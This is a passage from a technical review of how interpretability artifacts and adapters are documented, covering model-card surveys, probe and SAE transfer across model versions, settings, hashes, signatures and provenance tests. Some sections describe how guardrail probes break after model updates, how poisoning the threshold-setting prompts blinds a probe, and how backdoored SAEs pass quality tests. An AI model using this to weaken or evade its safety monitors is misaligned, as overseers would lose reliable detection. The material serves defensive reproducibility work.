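Documentation can be present without being informative. Erfan and colleagues found a description for 99.99% of their models, but only 211 models (0.22%) had one with more than placeholder content. Liang and colleagues used software to sort the sentences in evaluation sections by topic, and it found actual results in only 26.9% of those sections. That would be about 4% of all cards, though the software probably missed some.

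*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) applies 22 yes-or-no questions to 132 documents: 50 Hugging Face cards, 24 model cards on GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 GitHub pages that did not claim to be model cards. Documents of clearly different quality passed the question of whether they described the model's intended inputs. A card that called its model a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" passed because it implied that the input should be Dutch text. Nvidia's card for a detector of people in images also passed, but it gave the exact image dimensions and warned that the detector may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden. By the same standard, a probe's card that mentions only "deception" would pass.

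Even by this generous standard, fewer than half the documents answered 18 of the 22 questions. Only 32% named uses to avoid. Bhat and colleagues generally gave no credit for information in a linked paper, and 45 of the 132 documents linked to a paper without summarising it. A survey that followed the links would report higher rates. This matters for artifacts because their publishers are often researchers, who may have put the layer and the scaling rule in a paper.

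None of these surveys systematically tested whether the cards were correct. Bhat and colleagues state that their questions measure neither correctness nor completeness. An outsider could not check most of a card's contents without retraining or retesting the model. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues came closest to such a check by comparing headings with the text below them. In 21.6% of cards, the text under the model details heading did not match the section's purpose.

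Later papers can also misstate survey results. Yang and colleagues' best-known finding is that, among non-empty dataset cards, 86.0% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets fill in all five sections of Hugging Face's template, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets with no downloads. These figures exclude datasets with no card, and cards with four good sections count as incomplete. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, however, describe the 86% as the share of popular datasets that have documentation.

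### Whether better cards bring more users

Publishers might write better cards if doing so attracted users, and popular models do have longer cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most downloaded 10% of 66,909 models with the bottom 80%. The median card had 451 words among the popular models and 234 among the others. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to GitHub and papers.

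This doesn't show that the longer card attracted the downloads. A developer with many users has more reason to write a long card, and a large company can afford both good models and good documentation. Among the 500 most downloaded models, however, Chae and colleagues found practically no association between downloads and the number of safety and governance keywords in the documentation. The developer was a better predictor of the number of keywords, with Meta's and Google's cards containing more than Qwen's.

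Liang and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether model cards increase downloads. They picked 42 models that were among the 5,000 most downloaded but had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a card for each, averaging 597 words. The team added 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. It compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that it left unchanged.

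Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models, so the new cards had no visible effect on that batch.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it does not explain why only one batch responded. Chance is at least as plausible. Download counts also include automatic downloads by programs, as Wu and colleagues point out, and a card does not influence a program already running. If a few such programs started or stopped using one of the models, they could shift the average of a group of 16 considerably.

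Even a firmer result would only concern downloads. The experiment did not test whether publishers write better cards when they expect more users, because a researcher wrote all the cards. It also did not test whether people used the models more correctly afterwards, which would matter more for an artifact. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, though an artifact's publisher, who already knows the layer and the scaling rule, might need less time.

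### Prompts and automation

Bhat and colleagues tried to improve model cards by helping developers as they write them. They built DocML, an add-on for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write code and notes together in a "notebook". DocML displays the sections of a model card next to the code. It explains a heading when the user points at it, links some headings to good examples, and warns about empty sections before exporting the card. The user can also link a section to the code it describes, which software engineers call *traceability*, so that anyone who later changes the code can find the text to update.

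Sixteen people with experience of building models took part in the test, eight with DocML and eight without. Each got a notebook and an incomplete model card. They first chose between two models and completed the card, then built a new model and updated the card to match, spending about 20 minutes on each task. The researchers had planted three errors in the card, which contradicted the notebook on the software libraries, the training settings and a feature of the data.

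Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics to the card, and none of the eight without it did. This is weak evidence of an effect, because all three would be in the DocML group one time in ten by chance alone. Because of a technical fault, one of the three got access to DocML only at the end of the second task.

DocML did not help people find the errors. The researchers report that the group without it corrected ten of a possible 24 and the group with it corrected nine. This is the more worrying result for someone who relies on an artifact, because a wrong layer number in a card does more damage than a missing paragraph on ethics. DocML did help keep the notebook and the card consistent. Six of the eight people without it changed the card but not the notes in the notebook. This happened less with DocML, which stores the card's text inside the notebook.

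Bhat and colleagues did not think that a laboratory study could test the prompts properly, because they had told both groups about model cards shortly beforehand, which was itself a prompt. They would have preferred to watch developers use DocML over a long period, but too few developers were writing model cards.

Full automation has a stronger record, at least for simple facts. Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact in Liang and colleagues' survey, 542 got it from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that build a model and write part of its card. Without them, the share of cards with that section would have been about 0.3% instead of 2.0%. Software can also record attachment settings easily, because the program that trains an SAE must already have the base model's name, the layer and the scaling rule. Recording a layer number takes no reflection, so Gebru and colleagues' case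 for writing answers by hand doesn't apply to it. Describing known failures and unsuitable uses does take reflection, and software cannot get that information from a configuration file.

Pressure from users seems to have little effect so far. Hugging Face lets anyone open a public discussion on a model's page, but only 7.9% of models have one. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions in which someone alleged a violation of the AI Act, several of them about missing licences. One user opened ten of the 15, and others reported that user for spam in three of them.

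### How to count the documentation of artifacts

None of these surveys gives separate figures for probes, SAEs, text explainers or adapters. Smaller checks exist, such as a check of 80 public adapters, but none is as large as the surveys of models. Erfan and colleagues list PEFT, the main software library for adapters, among the most common libraries on Hugging Face, so their sample probably includes many adapters. However, they did not report results by library, and the fields they counted did not include the base model, layer or scaling.

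Some surveys exclude artifacts by design. Wu and colleagues removed every repository smaller than 300 megabytes because small repositories often contain no model. This filter halved the number of repositories, from 1,935,844 to 967,002, and would have excluded linear probes and small adapters. The survey also required at least two likes, which left 66,909 repositories.

A proper count would have to start by finding the artifacts. Adapters are the easiest to find, because their standard format includes a configuration file with a fixed name. SAEs and probes are harder, because Hugging Face has no label for them. Researchers would need to search names, tags and cards for terms such as "sparse autoencoder" and check the matches by hand. Searching only the cards would miss artifacts that have none, and would therefore overstate how often publishers supply documentation.

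Anyone measuring how often documentation is supplied would also have to decide what counts as one artifact. Google's folder of SAEs for a single Gemma model would have the same weight as a student's single probe if each repository counted once, but it could outweigh everyone else's work if each SAE did. It would be best to report the results both ways, along with the number of separate publishers, since one publisher's habits can determine the result for dozens of artifacts.

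The questions should be specific and have yes-or-no answers where possible. Bhat and colleagues began with broader judgements of quality, but their raters disagreed too much. Even with yes-or-no questions, agreement in the second round of trials was only 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then rewrote the three most disputed questions, and agreement on those reached 0.73. For an SAE, suitable questions would include whether the publisher names the exact version of the base model, the layer, the place within the layer and the scaling rule. For a probe, the questions would also need to cover the decision threshold and the data behind the reported error rates.

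For each answer, the raters should record whether they found it in the card, in a configuration file, only in a linked paper, or nowhere. Readers could then choose the standard that fits their purpose, which would prevent much of the confusion in the surveys of models. A random sample of about 385 artifacts of each kind would give a margin of error of five percentage points. If fewer than 385 of a kind exist, the researchers could examine them all.

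The last step, which the surveys of models omitted, would be to test a smaller sample for correctness. A rater could check an SAE's dimensions against the base model named in the card and look for contradictions like the one in Google's Gemma card. The rater could then connect the artifact exactly as the publisher describes and compare its output with a published example. If the publisher supplied no example, the rater can't finish the test, and the researchers should report how often that happens.

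## Identifying the base model, the files and the settings

Other people can reproduce a publisher's results only if they use the same base model, settings and files. It makes sense to record these in that order, because the right settings depend on the model, and the files should be final before anyone computes their hashes.

### Naming the base model

A complete entry for the base model contains:

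- the repository, such as Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct;
- the revision, which identifies one saved state of that repository;
- whether the model is the pretrained or the instruction-tuned version;
- the tokenizer, which is the program that splits text into tokens;
- the chat template, which is the pattern of markers and default text that the software puts around a user's message;
- the numerical precision at which the publisher ran the model, such as 16 or 4 bits per weight.

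A Hugging Face repository normally holds the tokenizer, the chat template and a configuration file as well as the weights, so the revision specifies all of them. They still need their own entries because users can override them. Someone who loads the right revision but skips the template, or loads the weights in 4-bit precision, gets activations that differ from the publisher's.

A new version number can cover several changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) compares 18 pairs of public models, each an earlier and a later version of the same size. In seven pairs, the developer had changed the configuration file as well as the weights. In version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, Mistral AI changed how the model encodes token positions and removed a limit on how far back each token can attend. Version 0.3 has a larger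 vocabulary. Meta's template for Llama 3.1 adds a default block of instructions that Llama 3's lacks.

The type of graphics processor seems to matter much less. Shire and Kim ran one model on two types and got identical activations at only one of 17 layers, but their probe's false-alarm rate changed by less than 0.3% at every layer.

### Using a probe on another version

Users often have a newer version of the base model, a fine-tuned copy or a quantized one. Shire and Kim tested the first case. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied each probe and its threshold unchanged to the newer version. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from moving a probe from the pretrained Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version. In one test the probe instead became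 too lenient, catching 73.8% of harmful prompts on version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct but only 36.5% on version 0.2.

The most common quality score for probes, the *AUC* (area under the curve), changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18 tests of the two changes. The AUC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3, two harmful prompts score 4 and 5, and the threshold is 3.5. If an update adds 2 to every score, the AUC is still 1, but the probe now flags two of the three harmless prompts.

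A user can correct the threshold without new labels if the publisher shares the harmless prompts used to set it. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 such prompts through the later version and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the nine tests, false alarms returned to within 2% of the target on average, but detection did not always recover fully. On the Mistral-7B pair with the largest rise, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the correction, compared with 39.6% on the original model.

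Fine-tuning can also lower the AUC itself. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four properties on two models and tested them after 12 kinds of update. The AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 0.8–3.3% of cases after quantization, but in 43–54% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA or similar methods. Merging the adapter into the weights made almost no difference. Across all updates, large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detected private information, but in 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording.

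*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a much better result. Tsatsos trained probes on four pretrained models and applied them to the developer's instruction-tuned version of each model and to a version that DeepSeek had trained on its reasoning model's output. The AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) also found that many probes carried over from pretrained to instruction-tuned models.

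Differences in testing probably explain part of the gap. Tsatsos used XSTest, the same prompts used for Duan's most stable probes, and picked a good layer for each model, whereas Duan tested six fixed layers whether or not they suited the probe. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that even on XSTest, the AUC of probes for Qwen2.5-3B fell by 0.08 to 0.10 after the model was lightly fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. A publisher therefore can't infer from one successful transfer that a probe will work on other versions of a model.

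### Using an SAE on another version

An SAE can still rebuild activations well on a new version of a model while different features become active. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six pretrained models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. The SAEs performed 7–8% worse at rebuilding activations. Switching the test texts from web pages to conversations accounted for about 5%, and switching the model accounted for only 2–3%.

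The researchers then looked at tokens on which the two models' activations differed substantially. Of the features active in either model on such a token, only 10–50% were active in both. This matters to a user who wants to know which features respond to harmful requests. When they picked the 64 features most associated with such requests in each version of Gemma 2 2B, only five were on both lists.

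An SAE trained on a pretrained model doesn't always reconstruct the chat version's activations well. Tsatsos summarises earlier work in which an SAE for the pretrained Mistral-7B was almost as good on the chat model as one trained on the chat model itself, but an SAE for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model failed on the chat version.

A little fine-tuning is enough to change a model's SAE features. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 reasoning examples and ran Google's SAEs on the result. At layer 22, activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.960, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity of the SAE features was only 0.557 at that layer and 0.874 at layer 7.

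Two other studies also found the largest changes in late layers. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), SAEs for the pretrained Dream-7B, which generates text differently from most language models, worked on the instruction-tuned version at five layers but not at the deepest. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found only small changes overall, concentrated in about ten features, but the largest change at layer 27 was more than four times the largest at layer 6.

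Quantization can do a lot of harm to SAEs, though it did little to Duan's probes. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B to fewer and fewer bits and ran one of Google's SAEs on each version. A feature counted as surviving if its strength across 500,000 tokens correlated above 0.9 with its strength in the original model. The table also shows *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

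| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits the model predicted text better than the original, but almost a fifth of the features no longer matched. A user who judged the quantized model only by its text would have no reason to suspect the mismatch. At 6 bits the lost features were still partly recognisable, but at 4 bits more than half of all features had a correlation below 0.5. Duan used the simplest kind of rounding, and the more careful methods in common use may do less damage.

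Developers also shrink models by *pruning*, which sets some weights to zero. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), Google's SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variation in activations unexplained on the original model. Pruning half the weights raised this to 2.4% with a careful method and 7.7% with a simple one.

Given such varied results, a publisher should name the one version the artifact was trained on and list any other versions separately with their test results. A phrase like "works with Gemma 3" covers at least ten models, most of which the publisher has probably never tried.

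### Recording the attachment settings

SAELens, a widely used library for training and loading SAEs, has the most developed format for these settings. It saves them in `cfg.json`, next to the weights. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* explains the main fields and advises newcomers to copy starting values from published SAEs.

A mismatch causes an error only when the activation's length differs from the value of the field `d_in`. An example on the SAELens home page passes random numbers to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and gets features back. A user who makes any of the following mistakes will also get features.

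The `model_name` field takes a short name for the base model, such as "gpt2-small", which may differ from the repository's name on Hugging Face and doesn't include a revision. The publisher should add the repository name and revision. With the wrong version of the model, the SAE may reconstruct activations fairly well but still produce the wrong features, as in Galichin and colleagues' tests.

The way the user loads the model also affects the activations the SAE receives. SAELens usually runs models through another library, TransformerLens, which can shift a model's weights during loading so that the activations average zero. In a model such as GPT-2, this changes the activations but not the text output. SAELens' developers say it is often best to turn this off, using an option in a separate field. If the publisher turned it off and the user didn't, the SAE gets activations unlike those it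 was trained on, even though the user has loaded the correct model.

The **hook point** (`hook_name`) is the place in the model where the user takes the activations. In TransformerLens, `blocks.20.hook_resid_post` is the output of layer 20, and `blocks.20.hook_resid_pre` is its input, which is the output of layer 19. Models loaded directly from Hugging Face use other names, such as `transformer.h.1`, so a user who switches libraries has to translate the name.

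Users can easily take activations from the wrong layer, because Hugging Face's software returns them as a list whose first entry, number 0, comes from before the first layer. With layers also numbered from 0, the output of layer 20 is entry 21. The card for *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* states that layer L uses entry L + 1. Without that line, many users would take entry 20, and the results would probably look plausible because neighbouring layers have similar activations.

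**Start-of-text token (`prepend_bos`).** Many models are meant to receive a special token at the start of every text, and this field records whether the publisher's software added one. Leaving it out changes the activations of the tokens that follow. Some chat templates already contain the token, so the tokenizer may add a second one. The token's activation often has a norm many times larger than any other, and an SAE trained without it may reconstruct it very badly. The publisher should say whether users should skip this token.

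**Activation scaling (`normalize_activations`).** One common option multiplies every activation by the same constant, chosen to make their average length the square root of the number of dimensions. For a model with 3,584 dimensions, that length is about 60, so if the average length before scaling is 180, the constant is about one third.

A user who skips this step gives the SAE activations that are three times too long. In the formula *f* = σ(*Ex* + *a*), this triples *Ex* but leaves the offset *a* and the thresholds in σ unchanged. Many features that should be zero will pass their thresholds, and the strengths of the others will be wrong. This error is fairly easy to notice if the publisher states how many features are normally active.

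**Context length** (`context_size`) is the length of the training passages. SAELens' example uses 256 tokens, whereas the OLMo SAEs were trained on passages of up to 8,192. If an SAE was trained on 256-token passages, its training data included no activations from the 5,000th token of a long conversation. It may work on such activations, but the publisher's test results don't show this if the test passages were short too.

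The `dataset_path` field identifies the text the SAE was trained on, which determines the features it could learn. In Galichin and colleagues' experiment, switching from web text to conversations worsened reconstruction more than switching models did. Anyone studying chatbots should therefore check that the training data includes conversations, even if the base model is the right one.

### Settings for probes

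Probes have no equivalent of `cfg.json`, and activations are collected in different ways even for probes that all detect harmful requests. Duan took the activation of the last token of a chat-formatted prompt. Tsatsos fed the model plain text without a start token and averaged the activations of the last eight tokens. Shire and Kim averaged activations over all tokens of plain text for some models, but over only the tokens of the user's message for others. A user could not tell from these probes' weights which method to use.

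Many probes also require *standardisation*. Tsatsos, for instance, subtracted from each number in the activation its average over the training prompts, then divided by its standard deviation. The score is

*w* · ((*h* − *m*) / *s*) + *b*

where *m* holds the averages and *s* the standard deviations. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, these are 7,168 numbers on top of the 3,585 in the probe itself. A user who has only *w* and *b* will still get a score, but a meaningless one.

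The publisher can avoid the problem by building *m* and *s* into the weights and bias in advance. With *w′* = *w* / *s* and *b′* = *b* − *w′* · *m*, the simpler formula *w′* · *h* + *b′* gives the same score. The probe is then 3,585 numbers again, and the user has one less step to get wrong. Google did the same with the scaling of its SAEs.

### Working through the length-150 error

Text explainers have more settings, because the user must put an activation into a second model as well as take it out of the first. The card for anicka's Qwen explainer sets out four:

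- **Placeholder.** The activation replaces the input vector of one rare Korean symbol, for which the card gives both the Unicode number and the token number, 149705. The token number is correct only for this tokenizer.
- **Length.** The user must set the activation's length to 150.
- **Template.** The prompt goes through the chat template, after which the tokenizer must not add any special tokens of its own.
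- **Depth.** The prompt states how deep in the model the activation came from, as the nearest of 13 allowed percentages. Layer 20 of 28 is at 71.4%, so the user writes 71%.

Scaling a vector "to" a given length is easy to confuse with scaling it "by" that number. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, the vector (48, 64) has length 80. To scale it to length 150, the user multiplies each number by 150/80, or 1.875, which gives (90, 120).

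Someone who multiplies by 150 instead gets (7,200, 9,600), which has a length of 12,000 and is 80 times too long. The error factor always equals the vector's original length, because multiplying a vector of length *n* by 150 gives a length of 150*n* instead of 150. For the Phi-4 explainer, anicka's figure of about 130 suggests that the vectors there are typically about that long.

Two smaller errors are harder to notice. A user who skips the scaling enters a vector of length 80, about half the required length. A user who works out a factor of 1.875 for the first vector and applies it to all of them will scale only vectors of length 80 correctly. A vector of length 120 will end up at 225. Both errors leave the vector's direction correct, so the explainer may still produce a relevant description, though perhaps a somewhat worse one.

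The card includes code that carries out all these steps, but it appears below the site's standard instructions for several programs, none of which insert an activation. One of them prompts the explainer to continue the phrase "Once upon a time". A publisher can help by putting the correct code at the top of the card and stating that the site's examples do not apply.

### Fixing the version and checking the files

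Every saved change to a repository on Hugging Face has a 40-character identifier called a commit hash. Unless the user specifies a revision, such as a commit hash, the software loads the latest version, which may differ from the one the publisher tested. The loading examples in SAELens' *Usage Guide* name a release and an SAE but give no revision. Shire and Kim, by contrast, recorded a revision for both models in every pair. An artifact's publisher needs to record a revision for both the base model and the artifact.

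A revision is no use if the owner deletes the repository. If the publisher also lists a hash of each file, usually SHA-256, a user who finds a copy elsewhere can compute its hash and check that it matches. The hashes should also appear somewhere other than the card, such as in the paper, because anyone who can replace a file in a repository can usually edit the card too.

Readers need the exact SAE file even when they have the full training recipe, because retraining does not reproduce all the same features. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) retrained an SAE for GPT-2 from a different random starting point, and the new SAE shared only 23.0% of the original's features. When the change was instead to one in a million training data values, by the smallest possible amount, the retrained SAE shared only 70.5%. A finding about "feature 4,974" therefore applies only to the file it came from,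 since that number does not identify the same feature in a retrained copy.

Good test scores can't replace a hash either. According to *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), deliberately altered SAEs can score almost the same as the originals on standard quality tests.

The hashes should cover every file that affects the result, including the configuration file and any prompts used to set a threshold. To test the effect of tampering with these prompts, Shire and Kim added ten harmful prompts to a set of 1,000 supposedly harmless ones and used the set to reset a probe's threshold. The probe then caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

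Pickle, Python's traditional file format, can contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens the file, so a malicious probe could take over the user's computer. A safetensors file holds only arrays of numbers and their labels. Hugging Face recommends it as safer and faster, though neither format ensures that the numbers are right. Probes made with the common library scikit-learn often come as pickle files, but a linear probe is only a list of numbers and is easy to convert.

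### Signatures and component lists

A hash shows that two files are identical but not who made them, so the publisher can add a digital signature. Model Signing, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), hashes every file in a folder and signs the list of hashes. If someone later changes the weights, or the layer number in the configuration file, the files no longer match the signed list.

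The publisher can sign the files with a private key or use Sigstore, a free service that removes the need to manage keys. Sigstore checks that the signer controls an account, such as an email address, and records the signature in a public log. The user then checks that the files match the signature and that the account is the one they expect.

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the key or account signed exactly these files. This would help a user tell kitft's Qwen verbalizer from kameshkanna's replica, which has the same name. A signature doesn't show that the artifact works, that the card is accurate or that the signer is trustworthy. The user also has to know in advance which account to expect, because an impostor can produce a valid signature from a different account.

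The two main formats for component lists, also called bills of materials, are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both began as formats for ordinary software and now have entries for models and datasets. For an SAE, the list would include the weights and configuration file with their hashes, the base model with its revision, and the training texts. If a base model turned out to have a serious flaw, a company could search its lists for every artifact that depends on it.

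SPDX has an entry for preprocessing, as Hugging Face's template does, and one for a decision threshold, which the template lacks. Neither SPDX nor CycloneDX has a dedicated entry for a layer or hook point, but a publisher could record one in the general name-and-value pairs that both allow. If software generates a component list from an incomplete model card, as in Erfan and colleagues' survey, the list will be incomplete too. Signing the list shows who made it, and the hashes let users check that they have the listed files, but neither proves the publisher's claim that the SAE was trained on a given model.

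### Testing where a model came from

Users may not know which base model they have, because a company offers it under its own name or the upload has no `base_model` entry. If the weights are available, the quickest check is to compare their hashes with those of likely candidates. But fine-tuning or quantizing a model changes the hashes, and then only a statistical test can show whether one model derives from another.

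*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether two models were trained independently, which requires the weights of both. Training starts from random weights, so two models with separate random starts should resemble each other no more than chance allows. The test creates altered copies of one model that are as likely as the original under the test's assumptions, for example by reordering units whose order is arbitrary. It then counts how many copies resemble the other model at least as closely as the original does. If none of 99 copies does, the chance of such a close match between unrelated models is at most 1 in 100.

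This figure is exact regardless of what data the developers used, but it relies on assumptions about the models' design and training. A second version of the test compares activations instead and also works when someone has disguised the weights or changed the design. It correctly identified the parts of Llama 3.1-8B from which Meta built the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

If only the model's output is available, the user can try the method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). It gives the model and its suspected base the same random prompts and checks whether their outputs agree more often than those of unrelated control models. The method assumes that fine-tuning changes a model only a little, so it could miss a heavily retrained copy. It could also wrongly link two unrelated models if the controls are unusually different from the model in question.

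*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) looks for traces of the order in which a model saw its training texts. This gives exact results too, but the tester needs the original developer's training data and its order, which few developers publish. The researchers suggest that developers could disclose part of this information, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The tests also need either a lot of output from the suspect model or several newly trained models for comparison.

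The closest work on adapters, *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026), measures statistical properties of the images a service produces. In a test with five LoRA adapters and five unrelated models, the method distinguished the base model and its adapters from the unrelated models with an AUC of 0.855, and the unmodified base model from its adapters with an AUC of 1.000. Ten models are a small test, and the researchers assume that the adapter's maker used the standard LoRA method and did not try to avoid detection. The results also vary with the adapter's scale, the constant *s* in *W + sBA*. Because the method measures images, it would need major changes to work on a language model.

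Anyone using a probe or an SAE needs to know a model's version as well as its origin. Tsatsos cites earlier work in which detectors for hidden behaviour transferred between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. But even knowing the origin for certain doesn't identify the version. The pretrained and instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models share an origin, as do all the Mistral-7B-Instruct versions on which Shire and Kim's probe gave such different results.

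## Checking an adapter before using it

A user can add a LoRA adapter's weight change to any model whose matrices have the right shape, including models the publisher never tried. Aharon and colleagues found defective adapters among those they had collected for a study of *merging*, which means adding the weight changes of several adapters to one base model. They recommend two checks before merging a public adapter, neither of which requires running the model. Both are just as useful to someone using a single adapter. The base-model check compares the model named in the adapter's configuration file with the model the user intends to run. The norm check measures the size of the weight change, and an adapter fails if that size is close to zero.

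### Measuring the weight change

An adapter adds the change *sBA* to each weight matrix it modifies. The scale *s* is normally `lora_alpha` divided by the rank `r`, both of which are listed in the configuration file. If the publisher trained with the `use_rslora` option, *s* is instead `lora_alpha` divided by the square root of `r`. With a rank of 64 and a `lora_alpha` of 32, *s* is 0.5 without the option and 4 with it.

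Hugging Face tells people converting adapters to its format that they can leave out entries they don't understand, and gives `use_rslora` as its example. This is bad advice for an adapter that needs the option. In the case above, leaving it out would make the software apply a weight change eight times too small.

The size of a weight change is its *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is the same calculation as the length of a vector. The total for an adapter combines all the matrices it modifies:

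‖Δ‖ = √( ‖*sB*₁*A*₁‖² + ‖*sB*₂*A*₂‖² + … )

Suppose *s* is 0.5, *B* is the column (1, 2) and *A* is the row (2, 1). Then *BA* has the rows (2, 1) and (4, 2), and *sBA* has the rows (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). Its norm is √(1 + 0.25 + 4 + 1) = √6.25 = 2.5. If the adapter also makes a change with norm 6 to a second matrix, the total norm is √(2.5² + 6²) = 6.5. An adapter for Llama 3.1 8B can modify up to 224 matrices, so the sum can have up to 224 terms.

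The size of *A* or *B* alone would be misleading. LoRA training normally starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so an adapter that has barely trained can be a large file that does almost nothing. Aharon and colleagues rejected one adapter, supposedly specialized for writing code, that was a 160-megabyte file with a total norm of 0.02.

The threshold was 1.0, and the four adapters that were kept had norms of 1.07, 1.55, 1.73 and 16.62. According to the paper, any threshold from 0.1 to 1.5 would have led to the same decisions, but its table shows that the adapter with a norm of 1.07 would fail at 1.5. That adapter had a clear effect on the model's maths, so a norm slightly below 1.0 doesn't prove that an adapter is useless.

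The formula also leaves out layers that are retrained in full. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, a publisher can train these alongside the adapter by listing them under `modules_to_save`. They have no *A* or *B* matrices, so an adapter whose effect comes mainly from them could wrongly fail the norm check.

### Comparing the base models

The base-model check requires the `base_model_name_or_path` entry in the configuration file to match the intended model exactly. Aharon and colleagues ran their tests on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from an account called NousResearch. If applied literally, an exact comparison with that copy's name would reject an adapter whose configuration file lists Meta's own upload of the same model.

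Other entries can't be compared at all because the publisher left them empty or gave the path of a folder on their own Google Drive. If the comparison fails, the user should accept the adapter only after finding out which model the publisher used.

Users can still apply an adapter to the wrong base model, because the loading software reads this entry only when they ask for the adapter by name and let the software fetch the base model, as Hugging Face describes. Someone who has already loaded a model can attach the adapter to that model instead, and anyone merging several adapters has to choose a single base model for all of them.

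### How many public adapters passed

To estimate how often a user would run into these problems, Aharon and colleagues searched Hugging Face for LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3. They excluded adapters they had already examined, shuffled the results and took 40 for each model. Of the 80, 62 loaded. Only six passed both checks, while 41 had a different declared base model and 11 had a norm near zero. The published counts don't account for the other four, all from the Llama search.

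The 7.5% pass rate doesn't mean that the other publishers supplied false information. A search for "Mistral 7B" finds adapters for every version, and the publishers of almost all those in the sample declared version 0.1 or 0.2. These adapters may work well on the declared version. They were unsuitable only for the version the researchers wanted, but a hurried user could easily choose one for the wrong version. Some of the 15 mismatches in the Llama search could be adapters for the right model under a different name.

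The researchers repeated the search for three more models. The percentages in the table are shares of the adapters that loaded.

| Base model searched for | Passed both checks | Declared another base model | Norm near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 of 40 | 81% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 of 40 | 81% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3 of 40 | 91% | 3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 0 of 40 | 96% | 4% |
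| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 6 of 40 | 43% | 29% |

The base-model check caught most of the problems for every model. Near-zero norms were common only among adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, so the 18% rate across the original 62 adapters is a poor guide to other models.

### What one unsuitable adapter did

Aharon and colleagues then measured how much the rejected adapters could damage a merged model. They merged the four adapters that had passed, which covered maths, code, general language and medicine, and added the two rejected ones in turn. They tested each merged model on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level maths problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks.

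| Adapters merged into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Maths accuracy | Programming accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.707 | 0.628 |
| Four that passed | 0.615 | 0.476 |
| Those four and the near-zero adapter | 0.612 | 0.476 |
| Those four and the Llama 3 adapter | 0.381 | 0.409 |
| Those four and both rejected adapters | 0.367 | 0.427 |

The near-zero adapter made almost no difference, as its norm suggested. The Llama 3 adapter lowered maths accuracy by another 23.4 points. Before the researchers introduced the checks, their set included both rejected adapters in place of two sound ones, and maths accuracy was 0.491, about 21.6 points below the unmerged model. They could easily have blamed the merging method for the whole drop, but choosing better adapters reduced it to 9.2 points.

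The adapter that caused the damage was Blackroot's *Llama-3-8B-Abomination-LORA*. According to Aharon and colleagues, its page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file listed Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. The publisher had recorded the correct base model in that file, and the upload's name also points to Llama 3.

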